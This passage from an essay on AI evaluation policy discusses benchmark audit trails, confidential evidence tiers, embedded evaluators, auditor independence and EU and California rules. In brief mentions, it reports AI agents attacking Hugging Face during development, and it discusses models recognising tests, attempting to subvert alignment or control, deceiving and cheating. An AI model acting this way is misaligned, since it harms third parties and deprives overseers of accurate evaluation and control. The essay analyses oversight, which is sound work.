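Ganhotra wants every score on a coding leaderboard to come with an audit trail. It should explain how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, which unstated requirements its tests impose, what steps were taken to limit leakage, and how much uncertainty remains. If some tasks are cleaner than the rest, it should also give a score for those alone. Ganhotra would apply the same rule to companies' internal benchmarks, such as the one on which Anthropic compared Claude Opus 4.7 only with its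 own previous model.

The table uses Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified to show what these rules would add. It combines the reasoning setting and number of trials, which Gringras and Salahshoor give, with OpenAI's audit of the benchmark. Blanks mark information the tester would still need to supply.

| What to report | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and reasoning | Claude Opus 4.6, maximum thinking; exact version: ____ |
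| Score | 80.8%, one attempt per task, average of 25 trials |
| Rest of the configuration | Prompt, tools, scaffold and test date: ____ |
| Sampling error | At most about 3.5 points either way (95% interval) |
| Known faults | 82 of the 500 tasks, from a review of 138 |
| Unstated requirements | Overly strict tests in 49 tasks, undescribed work in 26 |
| Leakage | Claude Opus 4.5 could recite parts of some solutions; result for Opus 4.6: ____ |
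| Score without the 82 faulty tasks | Between 77% and 97%; exact figure: ____ |

The last row is calculated from the 404 successes behind the score. The model solved 97% of the 418 sound tasks if it passed none of the faulty ones, but only 322 of them, or 77%, if it passed all 82 faulty ones. Anyone with the results for each task and OpenAI's verdicts could replace this 20-point range with a single number, though it would be provisional because OpenAI did not review the other 362 tasks.

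An eight-row table for every score can be useful even if most buyers don't read it. Ganhotra imagines an engineering director who sees "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a sales presentation and reorganizes a team around the model. That director probably won't study the table, but a colleague or a journalist could, and a rival company certainly would.

### Do people fill in the forms?

A checklist can only help if people complete it honestly and someone reads the answers. Reuel and colleagues observe that few people have adopted this kind of documentation in the past. They blame the work involved, since each new form asks evaluators to copy information they have already recorded elsewhere. In their database, the typical benchmark has only 10.7% of the documentation they look for.

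They propose software that collects the information automatically from existing records and accepts incomplete entries. The software removes much of the paperwork, but it can't recover a prompt or a test date that nobody published. It also leaves out most decisions made before a test, such as how the testers planned to handle a failed run. Reuel and colleagues leave those decisions to preregistration.

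Gringras and Salahshoor would rely on incentives instead. They want journal editors to enforce their checklist and funders to make grants conditional on it. They also want funders to provide access to models, which would help researchers who test cheap or old ones because they can't afford better. Conditional grants give researchers a strong reason to complete the checklist, but less reason to complete it carefully unless someone checks a sample of the answers.

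Nobody has yet shown that STREAM, VERSIO-AI or the audit trail makes capability estimates more accurate. The best evidence from AI on such rules is the NeurIPS programme of 2019, which coincided with more shared code but never showed that more results replicated. VERSIO-AI would be fairly easy to test. A journal could require it for a randomly chosen half of its submissions, then have reviewers who see only the abstracts judge how many claims go beyond the models tested.

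### Smaller claims for secret evidence

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that NeurIPS let authors keep evidence private when it is too dangerous to publish, but limit what they can claim from it. Authors would list every safety claim in a paper and assign each to one of three tiers.

| Tier | Who can see the evidence | What the authors may claim |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Everyone | Whatever the evidence supports |
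| Controlled | A confidential panel or approved auditors | A strong but qualified conclusion |
| Restricted | Nobody outside | Background only, not that a model is safe to release |

For each claim, the authors would also describe the version of the model they tested, the test environment, the surrounding software and the remaining uncertainty. The paper illustrates this with an invented model. Its developers publish that refusals on a public test rose from 71% to 94%. They show a confidential panel evidence that the model stays below a danger threshold on 2,400 private prompts. They also mention 90 days of monitoring without an escalating incident, but only as background.

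The invented example shows a weakness in the scheme, which is that the tiers limit a claim according to who has seen the evidence rather than how good it is. The developers in the example admit that they tested the model without agent software, did not estimate how often the grading models were wrong, and did not control for the model recognizing the test. A panel could confirm every detail of such a test, and it would still be poor evidence that the model is below the threshold in general. Readers can see the problem from the description of the test, which authors could supply without a panel or secrecy agreement. Vishwarupe and colleagues would introduce this description in the first year, and it is probably the most useful part of their plan.

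Reviewers would have to do much more work for the panel. The pilot would have five to seven members and take at most five papers per conference. Members could not judge anyone they had worked with in the past five years, which is sensible but shrinks an already small pool of experts. Reviews could also take a long time, given that METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic on one question.

The scheme would also miss many of the most important claims. Companies usually use a system card or risk report to announce that a model is safe to release, and NeurIPS does not review these documents. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies submit their most important technical work to NeurIPS because peer review gives it legitimacy. That may be true of a new training method, but a company doesn't need a conference's approval to launch a product, and it may release the model's successor before the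 conference meets.

Developers' concerns about security and trade secrets are reasonable. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that evaluators also need to protect their unpublished test questions from the developer, just as the developer needs to protect its model. One answer is a secure enclave, a sealed computing environment where a test can run without either side handing over its material. Carly Tryens, writing for the auditing organisation AVERI, calls this a middle ground between "share everything" and "share nothing" (quoted in MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, 2026). An enclave can protect a fixed set of questions, but it is less suited to an investigation where the evaluator needs to ask staff why they made a decision.

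METR's reading of Anthropic's private risk report is direct evidence that confidential review can work in AI. But Anthropic chose to show METR the report, so it is weak evidence that such review would work at companies with more to hide.

### A place to publish refutations

Disclosure does little good if nobody publishes the errors it reveals. In 2025, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues, including Donoho, proposed that machine-learning conferences create a "refutations and critiques" track, where papers correcting earlier work would go through peer review and count towards a researcher's career. Many corrections now appear in blog posts, which are easy for other researchers to miss and for hiring committees to ignore.

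A track could also reward careless attacks. Peer review through such a track might have caught the mistakes in the viral reply to Apple's puzzle paper, but it would have taken months. Researchers who cite a paper after a failed replication seldom mention the failure. A conference could help by linking each refutation from the page of the paper it corrects.

Schaeffer and colleagues proposed a formal track for corrections in a paper that NeurIPS accepted for a talk in 2025. Vishwarupe and colleagues still described the track as a proposal in 2026, so there are no results to judge it by. Individual corrections have worked in AI, as with the errors that Liu found in agent rankings, but it is unknown whether a formal track would produce more of them.

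### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators used to see most models only shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do harm while its developer is still training it or using it internally. It gives the example of OpenAI's agents, which attacked the AI company Hugging Face well before there was a final version of the kind outsiders would normally test.

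In September 2026, the heads of several companies called for evaluators to work inside AI developers. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter with more than 100 signatories, links to statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. Under the proposed conditions, evaluators would keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the company, and take no payment that depends on their findings. Companies would use several evaluators and let them explain where they disagree.

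Anthropic and OpenAI have done the most to act on these statements. Anthropic gave METR access for the study of its research speed, and OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine efforts to align or control them.

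The fourth organisation, Goodfire, will study how models work internally, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks much like contract work. That doesn't make it less useful, but it isn't an independent check.

Altman promised "employee-like access" in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo's staff can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

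The publication terms are better than the access terms. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Readers should at least learn where some of the evidence is missing.

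OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay makes sense for a security hole that others could exploit. But if evaluators find that a model is more capable than the company believed, a delay could leave the public relying on the wrong estimate until the next model comes out.

### Access alone is not evidence

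Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure the new access produces useful results. Cotra explains that this is difficult because companies don't make structured, standardized claims about risk that an outsider could verify or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Unlike a financial auditor, who can apply established rules, an AI evaluator often has to decide first what a good result would look like.

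Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests treating a safety test like any other experiment, by asking what the testers measured and which claims the measurement supports. One claim Apollo will assess is that OpenAI's models have not attempted subversion during internal use. The claim is specific enough that a single example would refute it, which partly answers Cotra's complaint. Confirming it is much harder and depends on how Apollo chooses the records it reads.

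If evaluators read 10,000 randomly chosen records and find no attempt, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000, which could still mean about 300 attempts in a million records. If the company chose the records, or supplied only those its monitors had flagged, the calculation would not apply to the rest. A modest random sample may therefore be better evidence than a much larger selection made by the company. METR's agreement seems strong in this respect because METR can sample the training run's records and set its own priorities within the agreed limits.

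Evaluators can also have reasons to be lenient. AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's independence standard, includes an employment check, but Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He also argues that the standard can't address evaluators' fear of losing access to the next model. Rules about payment don't remove that fear, because a company could still decline to invite back an evaluator like AVERI, which refuses cash from leading AI companies and their executives.

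A government could guarantee access, but its tests may be even less open. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. Tech Policy Press argues that CAISI's work may be rigorous but is not independent of industry influence. The Cato Institute (2026) objects that independent scholars could not check a White House plan for evaluating leading models, because the criteria and the identity of the "trusted partners" would be secret. It is hard to justify hiding who does the testing, even though there are good reasons to hide the exact questions.

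Of these remedies, outside evaluation has the best evidence from the AI field itself. The reviews METR did changed METR's own view of Anthropic's precautions, and preparing for one of them led Anthropic to find an incident it had missed. OpenAI's pilots are too recent to add evidence, since even the six-week one could not have finished by early December 2026.

### What the EU and California require

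Laws can impose requirements on companies that would never adopt them voluntarily. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them with standardized, up-to-date methods. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show that they comply.

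Companies that sign the code's safety chapter send the EU's AI Office a report on each model it covers, including the model's tests and risks. They have to publish only a summary, and only if doing so helps to assess or reduce the most serious risks. They may leave out sensitive commercial information. The code also requires them to give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time. Tryens complains that rules like this require secure audits without explaining how to carry them out.

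California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. When these developers release a new model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. They can redact trade secrets and material that would endanger security, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keep the unredacted version for five years.

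Neither the code nor SB 53 makes developers publish the prompts, scaffolds or task-by-task results that an outsider needs to rerun a test. An accurate summary can also mislead, as Anthropic's public statement about its research speed did. A regulator who obtains the full version can notice what the summary leaves out, but independent researchers have to rely on the summary.

By December 2026, SB 53 had been in effect for eleven months. Under the AI Act's original timetable, the European Commission could not start enforcing its rules on these models until August. It was too early to tell whether either law had made capability estimates more accurate. The usual comparison with financial audits is only an analogy.

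Lawmakers are considering stronger rules. News From The States (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all* that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits. A bill in the US Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would have outside experts judge whether companies' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable limits. A commentary in Fortune (2026) welcomes the bill because it would create a market for independent verification and draw experts out of the AI companies.

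A market could also reward the most lenient auditor if companies can choose who checks them. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system might protect AI companies more than the public. A company that passed a weak audit could cite it to regulators and courts as proof that it had been careful. The regulator could reduce this risk by assigning the auditor and requiring it to publish its methods.
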